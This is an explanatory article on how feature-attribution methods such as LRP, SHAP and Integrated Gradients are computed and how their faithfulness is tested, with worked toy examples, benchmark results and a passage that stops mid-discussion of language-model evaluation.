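# Are LRP and SHAP explanations faithful? How feature-attribution methods are tested and where they fail

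## What do LRP and SHAP compute, and what would make their scores faithful?

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the pixel intensities of an image or the values in a patient's record, into one or more output scores, such as the evidence that the image shows a tumour. To explain one such output, a feature attribution method gives every input feature (a pixel, a word, a table column) a number meant to show how much that feature pushed the output up (positive) or down (negative). For images, researchers usually display these numbers as a heatmap, with red for positive and blue for negative.

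Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are two of the best-known feature-attribution methods. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP, which passes the output score backward through the network, layer by layer, to the inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players. Researchers disagree about whether either method's scores are faithful, meaning that they reflect what a network computes, and about how to test this.

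Both methods are widely used. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies LRP to microscope images of tissue to see which pixels count for or against a classification. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies LRP to networks trained on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that model convection and have chaotic solutions. SHAP is even more common. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) call its uses in machine learning ubiquitous and argue that it can mislead people who make high-stakes decisions. If the scores misrepresent how the network reached its output, a pathologist may trust a diagnosis that rests on a flaw in the slide, and a scientist may report a physical relationship that the network never used.

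### How LRP divides an output

Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by learned weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through an activation function. The most common one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. We write xᵢ for the value that neuron i sends on, wᵢⱼ for the weight of its connection to neuron j, zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ for their product, and zⱼ for the whole sum at neuron j, including the bias.

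LRP sets the relevance of the output neuron equal to the output itself. It then divides the relevance Rⱼ of each neuron among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them put in:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The formula sums over j because one neuron may feed several others and collects a share of relevance from each. Applying it layer by layer gives a score for every input. Without biases, the total relevance stays the same in every layer, so the input scores add up to the output. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this conservation property to Kirchhoff's law, under which the electric current flowing into a node equals the current flowing out. A bias breaks conservation because it takes a share of the relevance that no input receives.

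The basic rule has a weakness when zⱼ is close to zero. Large positive and negative products can nearly cancel, and dividing by the small remainder produces enormous scores of both signs. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

This keeps the scores bounded, but ε absorbs some of the relevance at every neuron, and nearly all of it if ε is very large.

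Another way to avoid the cancellation is to treat positive and negative products separately. The αβ rule multiplies the shares of the positive products by α and those of the negative products by β, with α − β = 1 in the notation of Montavon and colleagues. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the version known as α1β0, which drops negative contributions altogether:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ⁺ equals zᵢⱼ when zᵢⱼ is positive and zero otherwise. Practitioners often use different rules in different parts of one network, which is called composite LRP. For instance, the tissue study uses the ε rule in its final classification layer and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers below.

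LRP is therefore a family of algorithms. Bach and colleagues define it as a set of constraints, chiefly conservation, and state that procedures with different results can satisfy them. A claim that a pixel is important according to LRP is therefore incomplete without the rule used to compute its score.

### How SHAP turns a model into a game

In cooperative game theory, a game consists of a set of players and a value function v, which gives the payoff v(S) that any group S of players could earn on its own. Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the payoff of the full team in the early 1950s. Let the players join one at a time, credit each with the change in payoff at the moment of joining, and average over every possible order. For n players, the Shapley value of player i is

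φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what i adds to the group S. The first is the fraction of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Lundberg and Lee make the input features the players and the model's output the payoff. A network cannot run on an incomplete input, so they have to define the payoff v(S) when only the features in S are known. They define it as the expected output given those features, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. In practice they approximate this by assuming that the features are independent and averaging the output over values of the missing features taken from data, or, more crudely, by replacing each missing feature with its average value. A simpler choice is to set missing features to a fixed baseline such as zero.

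The other obstacle is the amount of computation. With n features there are 2ⁿ groups, which is more than a billion for 30 features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP evaluates the model on a sample of groups and fits a linear regression to the results, with one coefficient per feature. They prove that, with a particular weighting of the groups, the coefficients of a regression on all the groups are exactly the Shapley values. This weighting favours very small and very large groups. With ten features, a group of one counts 70 times as much as a group of five, presumably because a feature's effect is easiest to isolate when nearly all the other features are absent or nearly all are present.

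### Leave-one-out, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients

Much of the debate about LRP and SHAP compares them with simpler scores. A feature's leave-one-out score is the drop in the output when only that feature is set to its baseline value. Its gradient × input score is the derivative of the output with respect to the feature, multiplied by the feature's value. The derivative is the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes slightly.

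A derivative at one point can miss a large effect. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so gradient × input gives x a score of zero, even though x is the only input and the output would be 0 if x were 0. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies the average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

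The methods differ widely in speed. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) timed three of them on VGG-16, an image classifier that was then a standard test case. LRP produced 204 explanations a second, Integrated Gradients produced 5.8, and a version of leave-one-out that blanks out patches of the image produced 2.4. LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, which partly explains its appeal for large networks.

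### One small function, four different answers

A simple example is a network with a single ReLU neuron, two inputs and no bias, which computes f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ − x₂). At the input (3, 1), the output is 2. We can calculate every score by hand, using a baseline of zero where a method needs one.

To compute the Shapley values, we need the output for each subset of features. The output is 0 with neither feature, 3 with x₁ alone, max(0, −1) = 0 with x₂ alone, and 2 with both. Adding x₁ first changes the output by 3, and then adding x₂ changes it by −1. In the other order, x₂ changes it by 0 and x₁ by 2. Averaging over the two orders gives 2.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂. For LRP, the products at the neuron are z₁ = 3 and z₂ = −1, which sum to 2.

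| Method | Calculation for x₁ | Calculation for x₂ | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP | (3 / 2) · 2 | (−1 / 2) · 2 | (3, −1) | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 1 · 3 | −1 · 1 | (3, −1) | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | average slope 1, times 3 | average slope −1, times 1 | (3, −1) | 2 |
| Shapley values | (3 + 2) / 2 | (−1 + 0) / 2 | (2.5, −0.5) | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | f(3, 1) − f(0, 1) = 2 − 0 | f(3, 1) − f(3, 0) = 2 − 3 | (2, −1) | 1 |
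| α1β0 LRP | (3 / 3) · 2 | (0 / 3) · 2 | (2, 0) | 2 |

Most of the disagreement comes from the point (0, 1), where x₁ − x₂ is −1 and the ReLU turns it into 0. Shapley values and leave-one-out evaluate the function there, but the other methods don't. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), which stays in the region where the neuron is active, and basic LRP and gradient × input use only what happens at (3, 1). Without the ReLU, f = x₁ − x₂, and every method in the table except α1β0 gives (3, −1). Samek and colleagues prove this agreement in general for linear models without a bias.

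The top three rows also coincide for a general reason. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves that LRP with the ε rule is equivalent to gradient × input whenever all the activation functions are ReLUs, apart from the small amount of relevance absorbed by ε. An active ReLU neuron outputs exactly its sum zⱼ, so the zⱼ in LRP's denominator cancels against the neuron's output, leaving the ordinary chain rule for derivatives. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores only if the network also has no biases, which makes it linear along the line from zero to the input. With other activation functions, LRP's scores differ from gradient × input, sometimes greatly. The sigmoid function, for example, outputs about 0.5 for a sum near zero, where its slope is 0.25. LRP effectively replaces that slope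 with the ratio of output to sum, which is about 50 at a sum of 0.01. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε rule failed to give meaningful scores on networks built from such functions.

LRP's settings matter as much as the choice between methods. With ε = 0.1, the value used in the geoscience study, the scores in the example shrink slightly, to about (2.86, −0.95). With ε = 1, the value used in the tissue study, they become (2, −0.67) and add up to only two-thirds of the output. In a real network, the effect of ε depends on how large the sums zⱼ typically are. The αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 gives (4, −2).

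The methods measure different quantities even on this one-line function, so no single row is right for every purpose. Leave-one-out shows that the output would have been 3 instead of 2 without x₂, but its scores add up to 1, so they don't divide the output of 2 into shares. Shapley values do divide the output, but the −0.5 for x₂ is not the effect of removing it in either case, since removing x₂ changes the output by 1 when x₁ is present and by nothing when x₁ is absent. The α1β0 score of zero correctly indicates that x₂ supplied no positive evidence, but it doesn't mean that x₂ made no difference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the field and concludes more generally that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that a heatmap is meaningful only together with the assumptions behind it.

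### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

People often judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Earlier work had conflated the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge has a persuasive but false account of why the model made that prediction, which may be worse than having no account.

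Explanations can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words are highlighted, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights carry no information about which words the model used.

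Nobody has the correct scores for a trained network, so we can't measure faithfulness by comparing an explanation's scores with them. A person who could write down the true contribution of each pixel would already understand the network and would not need an attribution method. Asking people to mark the important pixels does not help, since they mark what the network *ought* to use. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, in which their method gave credit to leaf pixels as well as to the insect. A check that counts how much of the credit falls inside a box around the butterfly would penalise this explanation, even though the leaf may well have influenced the network, which would make the explanation more faithful than one that left the leaf out. The same problem arises in medicine, where Samek and colleagues warn that models can pick up image-quality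 artefacts that happen to correlate with the diagnosis. A hospital would want to see a heatmap that highlights such an artefact, even though the heatmap looks wrong.

The toy function suggests that even complete knowledge of the network is not enough to judge whether scores are correct. Someone must first define what a score means, such as the effect of removing a feature, a share of the output, or a local rate of change. "Is SHAP faithful?" is therefore too general to answer, but we can test, at least in principle, whether SHAP scores predict what happens to the output when a given feature is missing.

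Researchers have therefore relied on indirect checks, and Jacovi and Goldberg trace these to three assumptions, which they report without endorsing:

- Two models that always make the same predictions reason in the same way, so they should get the same explanations.
- A model reasons similarly about similar inputs when it makes similar decisions about them, so the explanations should be similar too.
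- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of each other. The deletion test, which removes the highest-scored features and records how the output changes, depends on this.

The last assumption already fails for max(0, x₁ − x₂), where the effect of removing x₂ depends on whether x₁ is there.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object that researchers typically use such checks to find one case where a method breaks an assumption, then declare the method unfaithful. They argue that such a case can always be found, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must lose something. For example, a reader cannot tell from two scores that f stays at zero however far x₂ rises above x₁. They want faithfulness to be a matter of degree, so that a method could be faithful enough for a certain model, task or region of inputs. This seems right, but the hard part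 is building a scale, which they leave as a challenge to the field.

### Four formal requirements

When the correct scores are unknown, researchers can still state properties that any reasonable score should have and prove which methods have them. Sundararajan and colleagues took this approach after concluding that the experimental tests they could think of did not distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the effects of unnatural test inputs. Four such properties come up repeatedly.

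*Completeness* requires the scores to add up to the output, or to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy, and conservation is LRP's layer-by-layer version. It matters most when people use the model's numeric output directly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums. However, completeness is a weak requirement. Bach and colleagues point out that dividing the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution satisfies it. In the running example, this would give (1.5, 0.5), which adds up to 2 but gives x₂ a positive score even though x₂ lowers the output.

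The *null player* requirement, also known as dummy, is that a feature the function ignores gets a score of zero. *Linearity* requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of an ensemble that takes a weighted vote of several models. *Implementation invariance* requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however much their weights and wiring differ.

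LRP's α1β0 rule fails the last three at once in a small network. Let one hidden neuron compute max(0, x₁ + x₂), let another compute max(0, x₂), and let the output be the first minus the second. For inputs that are never negative, such as pixel intensities, the x₂ terms cancel and the network returns x₁. At (3, 1) the hidden neurons have the values 4 and 1, and the output is 3. The α1β0 rule ignores the negative connection and sends all 3 units of relevance to the first neuron, which divides them between the inputs in the ratio 3 to 1. The scores are therefore (2.25, 0.75), so x₂ gets a quarter of the relevance even though the output doesn't depend on it. A one-neuron network that returns x₁ would get (3, 0) for the same function. The scores also violate linearity, because the two hidden neurons on their own would get (3, 1) and (0, 1), and the difference between those is (3, 0). Basic LRP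 gives (3, 0) for both networks, because the contributions of x₂ along the two paths are +1 and −1 and cancel.

Sundararajan and colleagues single out LRP for breaking implementation invariance, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the charge while listing SHAP among the methods that pass. (Kernel SHAP passes because it uses only a model's outputs.) Their example consists of two networks that subtract 1 at different places:

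max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂)) and max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

Both networks compute the same function, which returns 1 at (3, 1). Whether LRP gives them the same scores depends on how it handles the bias of −1. If LRP divides all the relevance among the real inputs, the scores are (1.5, −0.5) for one network and (2, −1) for the other. If the bias receives a share, as in the basic rule above, both networks get (3, −1), the same as gradient × input, but those scores add up to 2, while the output is 1. In this example, LRP can satisfy completeness or implementation invariance, but not both. Integrated Gradients satisfies both and gives (1.5, −0.5) for each network.

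How much this counts against LRP depends on what an explanation is for. If it is meant to describe the steps inside a particular network, two networks that take different steps should perhaps get different scores. But LRP's developers have not generally claimed that aim. Montavon and colleagues write that they seek a functional understanding of a model, which characterises its black-box behaviour, rather than a mechanistic one. By that standard the objection has force, particularly since, as Sundararajan and colleagues note, training can end at either of two equivalent sets of weights depending only on the random start.

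SHAP appears to have a stronger formal basis. Lundberg and Lee prove that, once one has fixed what a missing feature means, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: local accuracy, a zero score for features missing from the input, and consistency. Consistency means that a feature's score cannot fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every group of features. But the theorem applies to a given value function, which assigns a value to each group of features, and the same network can be given many value functions. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show that different choices give very different scores, which they argue makes the uniqueness result meaningless. They also show that some choices give credit to features the model does not use, because such features can affect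 the value function without affecting the model's output.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also both meet all four requirements, yet they can give different scores. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ limits the output along the whole path. Shapley values with the same baseline give each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

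## Does deleting the highest-scored features test faithfulness?

If a heatmap gives most of the credit for "goldfish" to the fish's head, covering the head should lower the network's goldfish score more than covering an equally large piece of background. Anyone who can run the network can check this without knowing the correct attribution scores. Deletion tests measure this drop in score, and researchers commonly use the result to argue that one attribution method is more faithful than another.

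### Deletion and insertion step by step

Bach and colleagues introduced the first version, pixel flipping, together with LRP. They used images of handwritten digits, in which removing a pixel meant switching it between black and white. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs. It has four steps:

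1. Score every pixel or patch of an image and sort them from highest to lowest.
2. Replace the highest-scored one with a fill value, such as black, the average colour or a blur, and run the network again.
3. Keep that change, replace the next one on the list, and continue.
4. Plot the output for the original class against the number of replacements, and average the curves over many images.

Faithful scores should make the curve fall quickly. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) gives the usual summary, the area under the curve, where smaller is better. Other researchers report the area over the curve, which is the average drop from the original output, so larger is better. We can also replace the least relevant features first, in which case the output should stay high for as long as possible.

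*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) paired deletion with an insertion test, which starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-scored pixels first. The model's output should rise early, giving a large area under the curve. With the same fill for missing pixels, inserting the most relevant features first produces the same images as deleting the least relevant first, in reverse order. Insertion adds something new only because it uses a blur as its fill, while the deletion test sets pixels to zero.

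For the function max(0, x₁ − x₂) at the input (3, 1), every method in the earlier comparison scores x₁ above x₂. Deleting x₁ first takes the output from 2 to 0, and deleting x₂ as well leaves it at 0, so the average along the curve is (2 + 0 + 0) / 3, or about 0.67. Deleting x₂ first raises the output to 3 before it falls to 0, for an average of about 1.67. The wide gap between the two averages means the ranking is good. But the test gives the same result for the Shapley values (2.5, −0.5), the LRP scores (3, −1) and the α1β0 scores (2, 0), because it uses only the order of the features, so a method could pass with scores that are wrong by a factor of ten. Ancona and colleagues proposed a stricter check, sensitivity-n, which removes sets of n features and compares the sum of their scores with the actual drop in the output.

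DeYoung and colleagues introduced two measures for text in 2020. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the predicted probability when the highlighted words are removed, and *sufficiency* is the drop when only those words remain. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency value near zero. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being positive. If the probability falls to 0.55 without the words "engrossing" and "never boring", the comprehensiveness is 0.40. If the model predicts 0.90 from those words alone, the sufficiency is 0.05.

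These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends comparing them with the results for a random order, which represents an uninformative explanation, and for the best-scoring order found by brute-force search.

LRP did well in deletion tests from the start. In 2015, Samek and colleagues found that on three large photograph collections it did better than deconvolution, an older method for projecting a network's activity back onto the image, and better than heatmaps made from plain derivatives. All five researchers had also worked on the original LRP paper, which doesn't invalidate the result. The derivative heatmaps were a weak comparison, though, because a derivative measures the effect of a small change and the test makes large ones.

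### Damage or lost information

The main objection to deletion tests is that a photograph with a hundred black squares is unlike any image in the network's training data. When the output falls, the squares may have covered the evidence the network was using, or they may have disrupted the prediction in some other way. Suppose that blacking out a fifth of an image lowers the goldfish probability from 0.9 to 0.2 when we follow LRP's ranking, and to 0.3 when we choose pixels at random. Random deletion then produces 0.6 of the 0.7 drop, so most of the drop doesn't depend on LRP's choice of pixels.

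*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) ran pixel flipping with black and with random noise as the fill, and concluded that both unnatural images and lost information contribute to the fall in the model's score. The damage depends on which pixels a method picks, so it can change the ranking of methods instead of lowering all their curves equally. Deleting scattered pixels leaves holes across the whole image, while deleting a compact region leaves most of it untouched.

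In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), LRP with the ε rule tied for the best deletion score on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, with an area of 0.014. RISE, which blanks out random parts of the image many times and averages the results, scored 0.044. On insertion, LRP was near the bottom with 0.28 and RISE was best with 0.50, even though both tests are meant to measure whether the same pixels matter. A plausible reason is that scattered black dots can ruin a picture, but restoring only those pixels does not make a recognisable object.

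In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues found a similar pattern for Integrated Gradients, whose deletion curve fell fastest at first and then stalled. They connected this to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a network, and noted that LRP and patch-by-patch occlusion did not encounter them. A method can therefore get a good early score by finding pixels that easily fool the network, even if they explain little about how it recognised the object.

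*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) tries to separate lasting effects from the effects of masking. The method takes two images that differ in one respect, such as background, and reveals both gradually from an uninformative starting image. At each stage it records how much the network's outputs differ. If the complete images get nearly the same output, any difference along the way counts as fragility. If the complete images get different outputs, earlier differences in the same direction count as evidence. Changing only how the images were revealed raised the total response by nearly 80% and more than quadrupled fragility, but barely changed the evidence. Lei You cautions that fragility does not prove that unnatural images are the cause, because it can also arise when the network is close to undecided between classes. Still, the result suggests that the size of a response to a half-masked image is a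 poor measure of how much the masked part matters.

### The fill value can change the winner

If the damage from deleting pixels affects the test, different fills should give different rankings of the attribution methods. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with 40 versions of pixel flipping, which combined five fills, four patch sizes and two image classifiers. The fills ranged from the average colour to new content painted in by an image-generating diffusion model. The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings when they removed the most relevant features first, and 23 when they removed the least relevant first.

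Their example with two fills and three methods shows how serious this is. Saliency here means the size of the derivative alone.

| Fill | Ranking, most relevant removed first | Ranking, least relevant removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels from a random training image | Integrated Gradients, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | LRP, saliency, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, saliency |

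Integrated Gradients ranks either first or last in every column, and changing the fill or the order is enough to move it from one to the other. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone who wanted to promote a particular method could choose the setup in which it ranks first.

They trace the disagreement to how quickly the output falls when features are deleted in random order. If it drops to near zero almost immediately, a good explanation can do little better than random when the most relevant features are deleted first. If it barely falls, a good explanation can do little better than random when the least relevant features are deleted first. When deleted features are replaced with the most disruptive values, random rankings even beat established attribution methods in both orders.

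The fill's effect also depends on the network. Blücher and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, that differed only in their training. Patches of average colour badly disrupted the standard copy, but the copy trained on heavily altered images still recognised the objects confidently when much of the image was gone. We therefore can't tell just by looking at a masked image whether it is off-distribution for a particular network.

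To fix this, they subtract the area under the most-relevant-first curve from the area under the least-relevant-first curve. A random ranking then scores zero on average, whatever the fill. In the small example above, the difference is 1.67 − 0.67 = 1. This combined measure reduced the number of different rankings from 17 and 23 to 7, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across the 40 setups fell from about 0.011 to 0.0005. This consistency is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the agreed ranking is correct, because all 40 setups still run the network on altered images.

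On the combined measure, with 25 patches per image, the scores were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, same fill as the test | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, different fill | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.33 |
| Saliency | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 |
| Gradient × input | 0.05 |

Shapley values have a built-in advantage in this test because they are computed by blanking out the same 25 patches that the test blanks out. Using a different fill in the test removes some of that advantage, but they still score best. This is good evidence that Shapley values predict what happens when patches disappear, though computing them takes a great many runs of the network. LRP comes fairly close with a single backward pass. Its large lead over gradient × input must come from rules other than ε, since the ε rule alone nearly reproduces gradient × input in a ReLU network.

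More realistic fills don't fully solve the problem either. If the test deletes a dog's head and a diffusion model paints in a plausible new one, the output may stay high even though the network relied on the head. The test then measures whether the head can be predicted from the rest of the image. The same choice of fill arises in SHAP whenever a missing feature has to be replaced.

### Remove and retrain

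In 2019, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed getting rid of the off-distribution problem by training a new network on the damaged images. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Compute attributions for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-scored pixels with the fill.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
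4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat for other shares and other attribution methods.

The new network was trained on masked images, so its errors should come from lost information. Lower accuracy therefore means the attribution method found the important pixels. ROAR found that many popular methods were no better than removing pixels at random. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the result on three small image collections. With 90% of the pixels removed, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) all did worse than random removal.

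A faithful explanation can do badly on ROAR, because ROAR tests a retrained model instead of the one being explained. Suppose a dataset has two identical columns, x₁ and x₂. A trained model uses only x₁, and a faithful explanation gives x₁ all the credit. ROAR deletes x₁ and trains a new model, which learns to use x₂ and loses no accuracy, so the correct explanation appears worthless. An explanation that credits x₂ would get the same result, although the original model ignores x₂. ROAR measures whether the deleted features held information found nowhere else in the dataset. The original model may rely on different features. Photographs contain many near-copies, because neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information.

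Cai and colleagues identify another cause, which they call the sign issue. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so it leaves those with strongly negative scores, which are often informative, until last. For example, a large wheel may be stronger evidence for "truck" than for "car" and so get a negative score in the explanation of "car". The retrained network can still use the wheel to recognise cars after the other features are removed. A feature can get a negative score even if it raises the network's raw score for "car", because it may raise the score for "truck" by more and so lower the *probability* of "car".

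They propose keeping the highest-scored features, deleting the rest and then retraining, so that higher accuracy is better. A cheaper variant freezes the network's hidden layers and retrains only its final classification layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, it ran about 100 times as fast as full retraining. The example with two identical columns shows that these changes are not equally useful:

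| Test | Explanation credits x₁ (correct) | Explanation credits x₂ (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the credited feature from the original model's input | Output changes | Output stays the same |
| ROAR | No loss of accuracy | No loss of accuracy |
| Keep the credited feature and retrain fully | Full accuracy | Full accuracy |
| Keep the credited feature and retrain only the final layer | Full accuracy | Accuracy at chance, if the hidden layers ignore x₂ |

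Keeping the highest-scored features instead of deleting them resolves the sign issue, but the hidden layers must be frozen to restrict the test to features the original model uses. Despite its faults, the plain deletion test also gives the correct result in this case.

Integrated Gradients did best in every small-scale comparison that kept the highest-scored features. Cai and colleagues present this as support for their tests, because they expected that result on theoretical grounds. This is weak support, since the tests are meant to check whether the method favoured on those grounds is any good. The results were less consistent in their larger experiment, where they measured the gap between accuracy after keeping the relevant pixels and accuracy after removing them. For Integrated Gradients, this gap was 21.5 on ResNet-50 and only 3.3 on Swin-T, an image transformer.

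One reason they suggest is that contributions can cancel. For f = (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives both inputs a score of zero, although setting either one to zero changes the output from 0 to 1. Shapley values are also zero, because each input adds 1 if it joins first and subtracts 1 if it joins second, and the two orders are averaged. Any method that treats the two inputs alike and satisfies completeness must give this answer.

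### Masks that reveal the label

Retraining creates another problem, because the shape of the deleted region can reveal the label. If an explanation method always marked the top-left corner for cats and the bottom-right corner for dogs, deletion would black out those corners, and a retrained network could get every label right by checking which corner is black. Real heatmaps can reveal the label less crudely. If a heatmap outlines a bird precisely, blacking out the bird leaves a bird-shaped hole that the network can learn to recognize.

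We can measure the leak as the mutual information between the class C and the mask M:

I(C; M) = H(M) − H(M | C)

Here H(M) is the uncertainty about the mask, and H(M | C) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the class. With equally many cats and dogs, H(M) is one bit for the corner masks, and H(M | C) is zero because the animal determines the mask. The mask therefore carries one bit of information about the class, which is exactly enough to identify it.

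In ROAR, a leak makes a precise explanation look bad because accuracy stays high after the deletion. If we keep the highest-scored pixels instead, the same leak makes an explanation look good. The useless corner method would get a perfect score, since the retrained model could identify the animal from which corner was kept. This is a serious weakness of keep-and-retrain tests and one reason why removing pixels and keeping them can lead to different rankings of methods.

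In 2022, Rong, Leemann and colleagues responded with remove and debias (ROAD) in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. ROAD replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. If the neighbours are also missing, it solves for all the missing values together. The filled region blends in with its surroundings, so a network has trouble detecting where the mask was. ROAD also skips retraining, so it needs much less compute than ROAR and tests the original network. However, smooth fills work less well for large regions, where the surrounding pixels give little information about what belongs inside.

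Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid the leak by choosing the training masks at random. They divide each image into 16 patches and fine-tune the network on images half of which have one random patch blanked out. These masks carry no information about the class, and they can test every attribution method on the same fine-tuned network. They then blank out each patch in turn, record the drop in the class score, and compute the rank correlation between these drops and the total attribution in each patch.

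Fine-tuning ResNet-50 in this way barely changed its ordinary accuracy, which went from 76.1% to 76.9%. With the most damaging patch removed, its accuracy rose from 41.9% to 54.0%, so some of the original drop came from the unfamiliar blank patch rather than the missing content. The ranking of methods changed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.89 between the rankings before and after fine-tuning. Grad-CAM and its relatives, which build coarse heatmaps from a network's late layers, did best on the unfamiliar images before fine-tuning, while a version of Integrated Gradients did best afterward.

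Even that version reached a correlation of only 0.25 on ResNet-50. BagNet-33, a network designed to be easy to explain because it adds up evidence from small patches, reached 0.80 with its own explanations. The low scores for standard networks may reflect poor attributions, but they also reflect deleting one patch at a time, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The function f = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.1x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, shows the problem. Deleting x₁ or x₂ alone changes nothing, because the other keeps the maximum at 1, while deleting x₃ lowers the output by 0.1. The Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0.1), so their rank correlation with these drops in output is −1, the worst possible. Yet the Shapley values describe the function reasonably well, since it gets most of its output from x₁ and x₂ together.

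### Controlling how many words remain

Similar tests for language models have had the simpler fault of deleting words outright according to a cutoff. In 2023, Zhao and Aletras proposed soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency to avoid this. The soft sufficiency test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and otherwise sets the word's vector to zero. It then measures how closely the model's predictions match its predictions for the full text. The soft comprehensiveness test instead removes each word with a probability equal to its score, so it tends to remove the high-scored words.

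Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that a method can do well on soft sufficiency by giving high scores to everything. The test then keeps more words, so the model's prediction changes less. On film reviews, with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, random scores got a soft sufficiency of 0.132 (higher is better), compared with 0.089 for Integrated Gradients. But the random scores kept about 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients kept 18.

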